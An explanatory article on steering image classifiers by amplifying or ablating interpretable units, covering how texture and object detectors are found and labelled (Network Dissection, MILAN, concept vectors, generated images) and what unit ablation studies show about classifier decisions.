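# Steering an image classifier by amplifying or ablating its texture detectors and other interpretable units

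## What does it mean to amplify or ablate a unit in an image classifier?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and returns a category for it, such as "zebra" or "ski resort". It computes the category from the pixels through many layers of simple arithmetic. In a trained network, some components, or units, of these layers respond to things people can name, such as stripes, fur, snow, a bed or printed text. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) noted in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, when the finding was new, that networks trained only to name scenes contained object detectors, despite being trained without the objects' locations. Researchers can amplify a unit (turn it up) or ablate it (switch it off) and record how the category changes. They do this to learn which units a decision depends on, and sometimes to repair a classifier that relies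 on the wrong evidence, such as one that recognises water birds by the water.

A texture detector is a component that responds to a repeated surface pattern, such as stripes, anywhere in the part of the image the component covers. Most of the measured evidence is about components for objects, text, hair colour and backgrounds, and it may or may not hold for textures.

### From pixels to a class score

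A convolutional network processes a picture with filters, which are small grids of numbers. In VGG-16, which many of these experiments use, each filter covers 3 × 3 positions. The network slides the filter across the picture, multiplies its numbers by the values underneath, and adds up the products. A large sum means those values closely match the filter's pattern. A non-linearity then usually turns negative sums into zero. The result is a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter responded at each position.

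A layer runs many filters, and each filter and its map form one channel. The next layer runs its filters over the whole stack of maps, so it can respond to combinations, such as a stripe pattern next to an ear. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, and by the last one the maps have shrunk to 14 × 14 positions and the number of channels has grown to 512 (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*). A "unit" in a convolutional network is one channel. A unit's label is the word or phrase that a person or program has given to what the unit responds to.

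The maps still have to become a decision. In the simplest design, which Zhou and colleagues analysed in 2015, the network adds up each final map over all its positions, which leaves one number per unit, the pooled activation F. Every class has a weight w for every unit, and the class score is the weighted sum

S(class) = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃ + …

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. A final formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities without changing their order. The original VGG-16 has three more layers between the maps and the scores, so the sum does not describe it exactly. When Zhou and colleagues removed such layers from several networks, accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points in most cases.

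The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It also adds a class token, whose final state feeds the classification step. The tokens pass through alternating self-attention blocks, which mix information between tokens, and MLP blocks (small two-layer networks), which process each token on its own. Self-attention spans the whole image from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood. The "unit" of a transformer is one neuron in an MLP block. "Base", the smallest of the paper's three models, has 3,072 of these neurons in each of its 12 layers. Each neuron produces one value for every token, so it too has a kind of map.

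CLIP gets its class weights from text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image network and a text network together on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions, so that each picture's vector is similar to its own caption's vector and not to those of other captions. To classify an image, a user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a zebra", encodes the sentences, and picks the one whose vector is closest in direction to the image's vector. The sentence vectors serve as the weights w above. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, this gave 76.2% accuracy without any of the collection's 1.28 million labelled training examples. The image network can be convolutional or a vision transformer.

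### The two operations

Write a for a unit's output at some position in the image and a′ for the output after the intervention. Ablation is

a′ = 0

and amplification is

a′ = g · a, with a gain g above 1.

A gain g between 0 and 1 weakens the unit, and g = 0 ablates it. Amplification and ablation normally cover the unit's entire map and apply to every image that enters the network. The network is not retrained afterwards. Bau and colleagues forced the chosen unit to output zero and left the rest of the network intact. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) set the filter's weights and constant term to zero, which removes its contribution to the prediction for any input image.

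A unit that is moderately active on nearly every image rarely outputs zero, so setting its output to zero gives the later layers an unusual input. Some researchers therefore use mean-ablation, which replaces the output with the unit's average over many images.

Amplification also comes in versions. Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance in a large-scale visual system model*, rescaled all the maps of a layer at once, each with its own gain

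g = 1 + β · f

where β is an overall strength and f is the unit's tuning: how far its response to the wanted category lies above or below its mean response. Units that prefer the category get a gain above 1, and units that respond to it less than average get a gain below 1. At β = 0.75 the average change in activity was 28.5%, so these are fairly gentle adjustments.

The other version sets the unit's output to a fixed high value, whatever its current output. The difference matters when that output is zero, because multiplying it has no effect, while a fixed value adds evidence that was never in the picture. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) applies this version to learned features (directions that can combine many units) in a CLIP model connected to a language model. The experimenters zeroed the features most active for an image's true label and set those of a randomly chosen label to a fixed strength.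 The generated text moved towards the new label, but the method carried some risk of corrupting the model.

### An invented example

Take a classifier with three units in its last layer and two classes. A photograph of a zebra produces these numbers:

| Unit | Pooled activation | Zebra weight | Adds to zebra | Horse weight | Adds to horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
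| Mane | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Grass | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Class score** | | | **4.6** | | **2.2** |

The stripe unit adds 3.0 to the zebra score and subtracts 1.0 from the horse score. Ablating it removes both contributions, which lowers the zebra score to 1.6 and raises the horse score to 3.2, so the classifier's answer changes from zebra to horse.

With a gain g on the stripe unit, the zebra score is 3g + 1.6 and the horse score is 3.2 − g. Zebra's margin over horse is therefore 4g − 1.6, which becomes negative when g falls below 0.4. Reducing the unit to a third of its strength therefore changes the classifier's answer, but halving it does not. Doubling the unit's strength raises the margin from 2.4 to 6.4, which makes the classifier more confident without changing its answer. An experiment that only counts correct answers would miss the effects of both halving and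 doubling.

Suppose a picture of a horse behind a striped fence produces the same three activations as the picture of the zebra. The intact classifier labels both pictures zebra. Ablating the stripe unit corrects the label for the horse but makes the label for the zebra wrong. No other gain can do better, because the final weights receive identical inputs from the two pictures and so give them the same label. The network lost the information that distinguished the stripes on the fence from those on the zebra when it summed each map over its positions. Separating the two animals would require intervening at chosen places in the image, changing the gain from image to image, or using another unit that distinguishes fences from hides.

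### Why earlier layers are harder to predict

The arithmetic works out neatly because the stripe unit sits directly before the class scores, but texture detectors often sit earlier in the network. Zhou and colleagues wrote in their 2018 account of ablation that lower layers tend to hold units for textures and shapes, and higher layers hold units for things like dog heads and bicycle wheels. A change in a lower layer has to pass through every later filter and non-linearity to reach the scores.

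Even a single later unit can keep the effects of changing early units from adding up. Suppose it adds the stripe and mane activations, subtracts 4, and outputs zero if the result is negative. With stripes at 2 and mane at 3, it outputs 1. Ablating either one lowers the output by 1, to 0, but ablating both also lowers it by 1, not 2. Doubling the stripe activation triples the output. The effect of changing an early unit therefore depends on what else is in the picture and on which other units someone has altered.

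Lindsay and Miller measured how closely a unit's preference matches its influence on the network's answer. For each feature map in VGG-16, they compared its tuning to 20 object categories with its gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering its activity would make the network more likely to choose a given category. The correlation rose from about 0.2 in the first layers to about 0.5 in the last. Even in the final four convolutional layers, some units that strongly preferred a category had a negative gradient for it, so amplifying them would have made that answer less likely. They also showed the network striped gratings and amplified units according to the orientation they preferred. The pattern of amplification faded in later layers, as raising the units that preferred an orientation in one layer did not reliably raise the units that preferred it in the next. Gratings are a simple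 texture, but this experiment used the units' tuning to the angle of the stripes, not to stripes in general.

In a transformer, the result of ablating a neuron depends on which of its routes to the output is ablated. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, distinguished three effects. The direct effect, which skips all later layers, is negligible. The second-order effect passes through the later self-attention blocks and then straight to the output. The indirect effect is the total change in the output when the neuron is altered and everything downstream recomputes. Mean-ablating the indirect effects of all neurons in layer 9 of a 12-layer CLIP model left ImageNet accuracy at 52.3%, while mean-ablating their second-order effects lowered it to 29.6%. They attribute the gap to self-repair, in which other neurons that encode the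 same concept make up for the missing ones. An ablation that changes little is therefore weak evidence that the concept plays no part in the decision, since other neurons may have compensated.

### Three senses of "attend"

People often describe amplification as making a classifier "attend" to stripes, but the word has at least three meanings here. In a transformer, attention refers to the self-attention block, which computes how much information each token takes from every other. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, argues that self-attention is less like attention in the brain than earlier machine learning attention mechanisms were, and cautions that attention weights may not explain a model's behaviour.

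A second meaning is where in the picture the evidence for an answer lies. For the simple design above, the class activation map of Zhou and colleagues shows this exactly. It multiplies each unit's map by that unit's weight for the class and adds the results position by position, so the values in the resulting map sum to the class score. For the horse behind the fence, the map for "zebra" would be bright along the planks.

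The third meaning of "attend" is how much each feature counts in the decision. Psychologists study a counterpart in people and animals called feature-based attention. According to Lindsay, attending to a colour or an orientation changes the activity of neurons that represent it anywhere in the visual field. Applying a gain to a whole feature map has a similar effect, so amplification directly changes attention in this third sense. Attention in the other two senses may change as a result. Ablating the stripe unit darkens the planks in the class activation map, and altering a neuron in a transformer changes the tokens from which later blocks compute their attention weights.

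### How researchers score the result

Overall accuracy, the share of all test images that a classifier gets right, may barely change even when ablating a unit greatly lowers accuracy on a few classes. Zhou and colleagues ablated a unit that detects beds in a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. With equally many test images per class, a fall of 23 percentage points in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by about 0.06 points.

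Researchers have computed the second measure, accuracy on one class, in two ways. Zhou and colleagues counted how many images of the class the network still labelled correctly when choosing among all 365 classes. Bau and colleagues used a balanced two-way test of the class against everything else, in which guessing scores 50%. An accuracy of 55% is therefore respectable by Zhou's method but barely better than guessing by Bau's.

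Neither measure isolates the horse behind the fence, because the network gets most images of its class right. For such cases, researchers group the test images by class and by spurious cue, which is a feature that tends to appear with a class in the training images but doesn't define it. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any of these groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a test called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of water or land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network with standard training reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is the class and gender is the spurious cue, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Researchers still report both numbers on both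 datasets, as in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025).

One accuracy figure is not enough to describe the effect of ablating a unit. For example, the invented classifier could be tested on 50 zebras, 45 horses in open fields with no stripes in view, and 5 horses behind striped fences. The intact classifier scores 95% overall and 0% on its worst group, the fenced horses. With the stripe unit ablated, it classifies every horse correctly and every zebra incorrectly. Overall accuracy drops to 50%, accuracy on horses rises from 90% to 100%, and worst-group accuracy is still 0% because the zebras are now the worst group.

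## How are texture detectors found and labelled?

Unlike the units of the invented zebra classifier, the hundreds of units in a layer of a real network have no names, so anyone who wants to ablate "the stripe unit" first has to find it, if it exists. Researchers usually start by showing the network many pictures and noting which parts of them each unit responds to most strongly. They then need a way to describe what those parts have in common.

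### Matching units to a list of concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, pioneered automatic labelling by scoring how well the areas of a picture where a unit responds most strongly overlap with the areas that show a known concept. The method needs pictures in which the concepts are already marked, so they merged five labelled datasets into one, called Broden. It has 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels cover an outlined region of a picture, but a texture label applies to the whole picture. The 47 textures, such as "chequered", average about 140 pictures each, compared with 491 for each object.

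The method labels a unit in five steps:

1. Run every picture through the network and record the unit's output at every position of its map.
2. Find the threshold that the output exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the region where the output exceeds the threshold.
4. Compare the marked regions with the labelled regions of every concept.
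5. Give the unit the label of the best-matching concept, provided the match scores above 0.04.

The score in the last two steps is the intersection over union:

IoU = (positions both marked and labelled) / (positions marked, labelled or both)

Both counts run over all pictures that have a label of the same type, so a texture competes only on pictures with texture labels.

Suppose the collection has 100 texture pictures with 1,000 positions each, and two are chequered. The label "chequered" then covers 2,000 positions. A unit exceeds its threshold at 0.5% of the 100,000 positions, which is 500. If 300 of these are in the chequered pictures, the union is 500 + 2,000 − 300 = 2,200 and the IoU is 300/2,200, or 0.14, so the unit counts as a chequered detector. If only 80 are, the IoU is 80/2,420, or 0.03, and the unit gets no label. Even a unit that responded only to chequered patterns could score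 at most 500/2,000, or 0.25, because the label covers 2,000 positions and the unit exceeds its threshold at only 500.

A useful detector can therefore have a low score. In the 2020 version of the method, one unit in VGG-16 scored only 0.09 for airplanes, yet a threshold on its output separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy. The cut-off of 0.04 is somewhat arbitrary. Other values changed the number of detectors in each network but not the ranking of the networks.

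For the 2020 version, Bau and colleagues raised the share of positions kept to 1% and replaced the hand-made labels with a segmentation model, a network that outlines concepts in any picture. The list grew to 1,825 concepts, covering objects, parts, materials and colours but not textures. A unit for stripes would have received the name of an object or material that is often striped, or no name. The ablation experiments on those VGG-16 units therefore tested units with object, part, material or colour labels, though some of them may respond to a texture.

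### Do people accept the labels?

A program will always find a best match, even if it is a poor one, so someone has to check whether the word fits. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, reported such a check on AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, which they had trained to recognise scenes. Online workers first looked at the image patches that activated each unit most and wrote short descriptions of the unit. A unit counted as interpretable if other workers confirmed its description. Raters then saw 15 pictures with the active patches highlighted, together with either the human description or the automatic label, and voted on whether the phrase described most of the patches, without knowing where it came from.

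| Layer | Interpretable units | Texture units among them | Human label accepted, textures | Human label accepted, objects | Automatic label accepted, textures | Automatic label accepted, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 19 | 68% | 50% | 26% | 0% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 53 | 81% | 68% | 58% | 59% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 64 | 83% | 84% | 42% | 57% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 72 | 81% | 83% | 54% | 65% |
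| 5 | 194 of 256 | 23 | 96% | 90% | 39% | 75% |

In Zhou and colleagues' study, raters accepted human descriptions of texture units about as often as human descriptions of object units, and slightly more often in the fifth layer. These results do not really support the paper's claim that textures are harder for people to label than high-level concepts. The gap was much larger for automatic labels, with raters accepting 39% for textures and 75% for objects in the fifth layer. The 39% is based on only 23 units, but the automatic labels also did worse on textures in the third and fourth layers, which have more texture units. For the first layer, Bau and colleagues blame the vocabulary, since Broden's colour and texture words matched only a minority of the units well.

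In the same network, for example, the program labelled one unit with the texture "chequered" where people saw windows, and another "crosswalk" where people saw horizontal lines. A search of the automatic labels for stripe detectors would have missed the second unit, which is probably a better candidate than many units with texture labels.

The number of texture detectors also depends on how the network was trained. Networks that learned without human labels, for example by colouring in grey photographs, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. An AlexNet trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors than the standard version. Further training can also change a unit's label. When Zhou and colleagues continued training an ImageNet AlexNet on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in the fifth layer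 kept their concept. One unit first detected white dogs, was then labelled "white" and later "crystalline", and ended up detecting waterfalls. A list of texture detectors is therefore valid for one set of weights, and anyone who retrains the network has to make a new list.

### Telling a texture from a shape

A unit labelled "chequered" may not be a texture detector in the strict sense. It might respond to a chequered pattern only when a dark square is in one particular place, which would make it closer to a shape detector.

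Convolution makes it hard to tell a texture detector from a detector of an object part, because a unit's response moves across its activation map with whatever it detects, whether that is a stripe pattern or a dog's ear. Telling them apart requires looking at a single position in the map and its receptive field, the patch of the image that position depends on. If the unit is a texture detector, the output at that position stays high when the pattern shifts within the patch.

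Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, turned this into a test. They first generated several images for a unit of VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. Starting from noise, they adjusted the pixels to maximise

(sum of the unit's activations) + α · (sum of the images' log-likelihoods) + λ · (smallest distance between any two images)

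The log-likelihoods, from a model of natural images, keep the results plausible, and the last term makes the images differ from one another. λ was set to the largest value that kept the average activation above 90% of the maximum. The resulting images show what can change without greatly reducing the unit's response. For one unit, the images all showed a dark grid on a brighter background, with the lines in different positions and at different angles. For another, they all showed a circular shape in the lower half of the patch, in various colours and sizes.

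The next step measured the effect of moving the pattern. Cadena and colleagues generated one image twice as large as the receptive field and adjusted it so that crops from every part of it activated the unit as strongly as possible. The index is

shift invariance = (average activation over all the crops) / (average activation over the varied images)

For a texture detector like the grid unit, any crop contains a suitable piece of grid, so the ratio stays high. No image can have a circle in the lower half of every crop, so the ratio for the circle unit falls. The second measurement used averages of pairs of the varied images. Averaging two grids with different alignments destroys the grid, and the texture units responded much less to the result, while the shape units still responded strongly. Across many layers, units that scored high on one measurement tended to score low on the other, though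 they form a spectrum rather than two groups. Later layers had less shift invariance than earlier ones.

The test also shows how easily a picture of what a unit detects can lead to the wrong label. A common technique generates a large image that activates the unit's whole map at once. When Cadena and colleagues applied it to a unit that responds to a circular pattern with rays, the result looked like a field of slanted edges. Someone labelling the unit from that image would probably have called it a texture detector.

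In the early layers of ResNet-50, which reaches similar accuracy on the same photographs, practically no units passed the shift test. ResNet-50 may still use texture, since the information could be in later layers or in combinations of units. But a researcher who wants to ablate texture detectors may find clear targets in one network and none in another.

### Descriptions in free text

Labels chosen from a fixed list are limited to the words on it. To avoid this limit, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a program that writes a short description of each unit. MILAN represents a unit by the 15 pictures that activate it most, with the active regions marked. To train it, the researchers collected such sets for about 20,000 units from seven networks and asked three online workers per unit what the marked regions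 had in common.

MILAN contains two models trained on these answers. One estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would give the description d for the set of pictures E. The other estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use the description for any unit at all. MILAN picks the description with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ · log p(d)

With λ = 1, this is the pointwise mutual information between the description and the pictures. That setting penalises ordinary words like "the" and produced clumsy phrases, so Hernandez and colleagues used λ = 0.2 and chose among 50 likely candidates.

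The second term discourages vague answers. Suppose the first model gives "objects" a probability of 0.05 and "striped fur" 0.04, but people use "objects" for 5% of all units and "striped fur" for only 0.1%. On the first term alone, "objects" would score higher. With both terms, using natural logarithms, "objects" scores −3.00 + 0.60 = −2.40 and "striped fur" scores −3.22 + 1.38 = −1.84, so MILAN would choose "striped fur".

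Hernandez and colleagues used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, to compare each method's output with the human descriptions. On four networks not used to train MILAN, it scored 0.31 to 0.38, while Network Dissection scored 0.21 to 0.25. They left texture words out of Network Dissection's vocabulary for this comparison, so the result does not show which method names textures better. A version of MILAN trained only on convolutional networks scored 0.34 on the neurons of a vision transformer, about the same as on convolutional networks outside its training set.

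These scores look less poor given how much people differ. The average agreement between the human descriptions was between 0.17 and 0.27 for the same four networks, although the two sets of scores may not be strictly comparable. Part of the disagreement seems to be about wording. For one unit in a scene classifier, the three workers wrote "plaid shirts and trees", "stripes and plaid shirts" and "plaid shirts, trees, bushes". All three mentioned plaid, but only one named a pattern separately from the objects that have it. Whether a search for "stripes" found this unit would therefore depend on who had described it.

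MILAN's mistakes can also affect texture labels. In a random sample of its output, it gave "diagonal lines" for a unit that a person had described as "horizontal lines", and "grates" for one that responded to surfaces with a pattern of lines. Its descriptions of unfamiliar things are sometimes vague. It described a unit for sea life as "similar color patterns", which would put an object unit on a list of texture candidates. It can also describe the surroundings instead of the marked region, as when it gave "athletes" for a unit that responded to the crowd.

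Labels can also be incomplete for polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things. One unit responded to dog faces and cupcakes, but MILAN's description left out the cupcakes. Someone who ablated it as a dog unit would unknowingly change how the network processes cupcakes too. Hernandez and colleagues nevertheless used MILAN's labels to choose units for ablation, including units described with adjectives and units for printed text.

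### Concepts spread over several units

All these methods assume that single units are the right things to label, but a concept could also correspond to a direction, which is a weighted combination of a layer's activations. In 2017, Bau and colleagues tested whether single units are special by randomly rotating the activations of AlexNet's fifth layer, so that each new "unit" mixed all 256 old ones. The rotation loses no information, and a matching change in the next layer keeps the network's outputs the same. Yet the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. This suggests that training lines concepts up with single units far more often than chance would.

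Many concepts still have no single unit that captures them well. For these, Fong and Vedaldi introduced Net2Vec in 2018, which learns a weight for every filter in a layer so that the weighted sum of their activation maps picks out a given concept. They found that a concept is usually spread over several filters, and that one filter often helps represent several concepts.

Concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, also start from the concept. Their standard example is the effect of stripes on the class "zebra". The user collects pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the direction for "striped". The method, called TCAV, then computes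 the share of zebra pictures for which moving the activations slightly in this direction would raise the zebra score.

In the invented classifier with units for stripes, mane and grass, suppose the stripe direction is 0.8 of the stripe unit and 0.6 of the mane unit. A step of length 1 changes the zebra score by 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the horse score by 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.2. Both changes are positive, and they are the same for every picture because the classifier is so simple. TCAV would therefore return 100% for both classes, since it counts the sign of the effect and ignores its size. A direction can also pick up something that tends to accompany the concept. If most of the striped pictures show zebras, the direction may include manes as well as stripes, so the user has to choose pictures in which stripes appear on many different things.

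### Testing a label with new pictures

The 15 pictures that activate a unit most may share several features. If they all show a crab on sand, we can't tell from them whether the unit detects crabs or sand. One way to find out is to make pictures in which only the crab or only the sand changes.

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, to make pictures that raise or lower a chosen unit's activation. The program repeatedly adjusts the generator's inputs, so the user does not need to guess the right words. The paper applies this method to units in the last layer before the class scores. In one ImageNet classifier, it examines four units that all respond to water. Each unit's activation averaged between 12.7 and 18.2 on the pictures generated for it, while none of the other three averaged above 2.7 on those pictures. The units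 respond to different kinds of water, so labelling them all "water" would hide the differences.

The program can also edit a real photograph while largely preserving the main object. Augustin and colleagues tested a unit that an earlier study had linked to the background of fiddler crab pictures. When they lowered the unit's activation on one photograph from 2.24 to 0.02, the sand disappeared, the crab remained, and the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" fell from 93% to 4%. On a photograph of a prairie chicken, lowering another unit removed the dry grass, and the confidence fell from 87% to 1%. These edits are good evidence that the units respond to sand and dry grass, but weaker evidence of the units' importance, because removing the sand changes the input to every other unit. Sand and dry grass also have a typical colour, so the edits do not establish that the units respond to texture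 rather than colour.

A newer method, from *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), uses image generation to find a unit's label. It begins with ten ImageNet classes, five that activate the unit strongly and five random ones. From their names and scores, a language model proposes a new concept, such as "red fruit" after "strawberry" and "cherry". An image generator makes five pictures of the concept, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a more general concept based on the top three, and the highest-scoring concept overall becomes the label. For about a quarter of the units, the label was not among the ImageNet names.

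Zaigrajew and colleagues tested each label by generating pictures of it and measuring how reliably these pictures activated the unit more than control pictures did. LINE averaged 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the best of three older methods averaged 0.84. The test favours LINE somewhat, since LINE searches for labels with the same image generator. Its score dropped when the search used a different generator, but stayed above those of the older methods. They also correlated the unit's activation on real photographs with another model's rating of how well the label fitted each photograph. LINE again had the highest average, but the correlation was only about 0.05, against 0.04 for the next best method. A concept absent from most photographs cannot produce a high correlation, but a label can also predict a unit's strongest responses and little else.

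Zaigrajew and colleagues also checked some labels by editing photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train brought the activation of the unit with that label close to zero. In other cases the editing program failed to remove the object or left visible flaws, so it was unclear whether the label was wrong or the edit was bad.

Most of their evaluation covers late layers, where objects dominate. LINE starts from a list of ImageNet classes, which has no words for colours or textures, so they expected it to do worse on some units in early layers. But its average score stayed above 0.8 in every layer they tested. A high score does not guarantee that the label names the pattern the unit detects. For one unit in a scene classifier, the two best concepts were "monitor" and "louver", with activations of 2.47 and 2.24. A person might guess that the unit detects a grid or parallel lines, and the language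 model's general concept was also a grid pattern. Pictures of that concept reached an activation of only 0.71, so the label remained "monitor". Either the pattern alone is not enough to activate the unit strongly, or the generator's grids did not look like the ones the unit detects.

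## Does removing a labelled unit change the decisions it seems to support?

A label describes what makes a unit respond, but later layers may not use that response, or may use it to recognise something the label doesn't indicate. Ablating the unit tests this directly by showing which of the classifier's decisions change.

### The ski resort experiment

In 2020, Bau and colleagues tried this on a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They ablated each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer on its own and measured how well the network could still tell a given class from all the others. This ranked the units by importance for that class. The four most important units for "ski resort" turned out to detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues then ablated whole groups of units:

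| Units ablated | Ski resort against the rest (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Ablating four of the network's 512 units removed more than half of its advantage over guessing when recognising ski resorts, and ablating 20 removed nearly all of it. With only those 20 units left, the network still recognised ski resorts well but hardly anything else. Other classes showed the same pattern. On average, ablating the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while ablating the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 percentage points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the group ablations on separate images, so the result does not come from picking units that happened to matter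 for the test images.

The damage spread beyond ski resorts. They are one class in 365, so getting every one of them wrong would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points, but it fell by 0.7. Other scenes also have snow and trees. Bau and colleagues also found that the units with the best-matching labels tended to be important to many classes, which makes a clearly labelled unit a poor target for changing only one class.

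They chose the units by their effect and labelled them separately. The experiment therefore shows that the units this network relies on for ski resorts detect things found there, but not that every unit labelled "snow" matters to that decision. Several concepts had more than one matching unit, and a second snow detector might do very little. The same paper does start from labels in an experiment on a network that generates pictures of churches, where ablating the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels. But a classifier, unlike a generator that has to draw a tree, can detect the tree without using it in its decision.

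Bau and colleagues checked their ablation results with adversarial attacks, which change an image's pixels too slightly to see but make the classifier give a wrong answer. When an attack made the classifier label a ski resort a "bedroom", the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees responded less, and those for beds, heads and sofas responded more. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units whose responses changed most were the ones that ablation had ranked as important to the original class or the false one. The attacks were designed only to change the final answer and did not use the ranking, so this agreement is good evidence that the ranking reflects how the network decides.

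None of these units had a texture label, because the list of concepts contained no textures.

### Which classes suffer

In 2018, Zhou and colleagues ablated many units in AlexNet, including the bed detector described earlier, whose loss mostly reduced accuracy on youth hostels and bedrooms. Ablating a waterfall detector lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points and also reduced it for fountains and hot springs. In a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, ablating a unit that detected trade signs on a white background reduced accuracy most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. Ablating any one of more than half the units in the fifth layer of the scene network lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points, but no single ablation lowered overall accuracy by even one point.

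To test how much a class's accuracy depends on a few units, Zhou and colleagues ablated the unit whose removal lowered it most, then the unit whose removal lowered it most after that, and so on. Averaged over the classes, ablating the first five units lowered class accuracy by about 28 points, and ablating the first ten lowered it by over 40. Ablating the same number of random units had almost no effect. Unlike Bau and colleagues, they don't describe using separate images to choose the units, so chance may have inflated the drops somewhat. With 200 test images per class, chance is unlikely to explain most of a 40-point drop.

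They also came close to testing whether a label predicts a unit's role. They fitted a simple model that used a fifth-layer unit's overlap scores with all the concepts in the Broden collection to predict which class would lose most if the unit were removed. They fitted it on three copies of the network, trained from different random starting weights, and tested it on two more. It predicted the right class for 38.7% of the units, compared with 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. Knowing what a unit responds to therefore helps a good deal in predicting what the network uses it for, but the model was wrong about most units. Zhou and colleagues give no separate figure for Broden's textures, so the result doesn't show whether a label like "striped" predicts as well as a label like "bed".

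### Selective units and important units

Zhou and colleagues were responding to a finding that seemed to make labelled units irrelevant. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had asked whether units that strongly prefer one class matter more than units that don't. They measured the preference with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

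Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on its preferred class and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on zebras and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time and measured the increase in the network's loss, a measure of error over the whole test set. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in loss was 0.095, close to zero. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, ablating a highly selective unit did no more harm than ablating an unselective one. They concluded that studying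 highly selective units might mislead people about how networks work.

Counting the damage class by class resolves much of the conflict. Suppose that ablating unit A costs 50 points of accuracy on one class out of 365 and nothing elsewhere, while ablating unit B costs one point on every class. Overall accuracy falls by 0.14 points without A and by one point without B, so B is about seven times as important by that measure. But A matters more to someone who cares about that one class. Zhou and colleagues found that the more selective a unit in AlexNet was, the less its removal hurt overall accuracy and the more it hurt the worst-affected class.

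Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that, in Zhou's results, removing a unit does not always hurt its preferred class most. This fits with Lindsay and Miller's finding that a unit's tuning correlates only moderately with its gradient. The effect of removing a unit also depends on how the network was trained. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet while randomly switching off half the units in the fifth layer, removing any unit in that layer caused a much smaller worst-class drop, and far fewer units had a recognisable concept. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, also reduced the drops, but by less. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, but the AlexNet in Zhou's main experiments did not have it, so the two groups were probably also studying networks that spread information differently.

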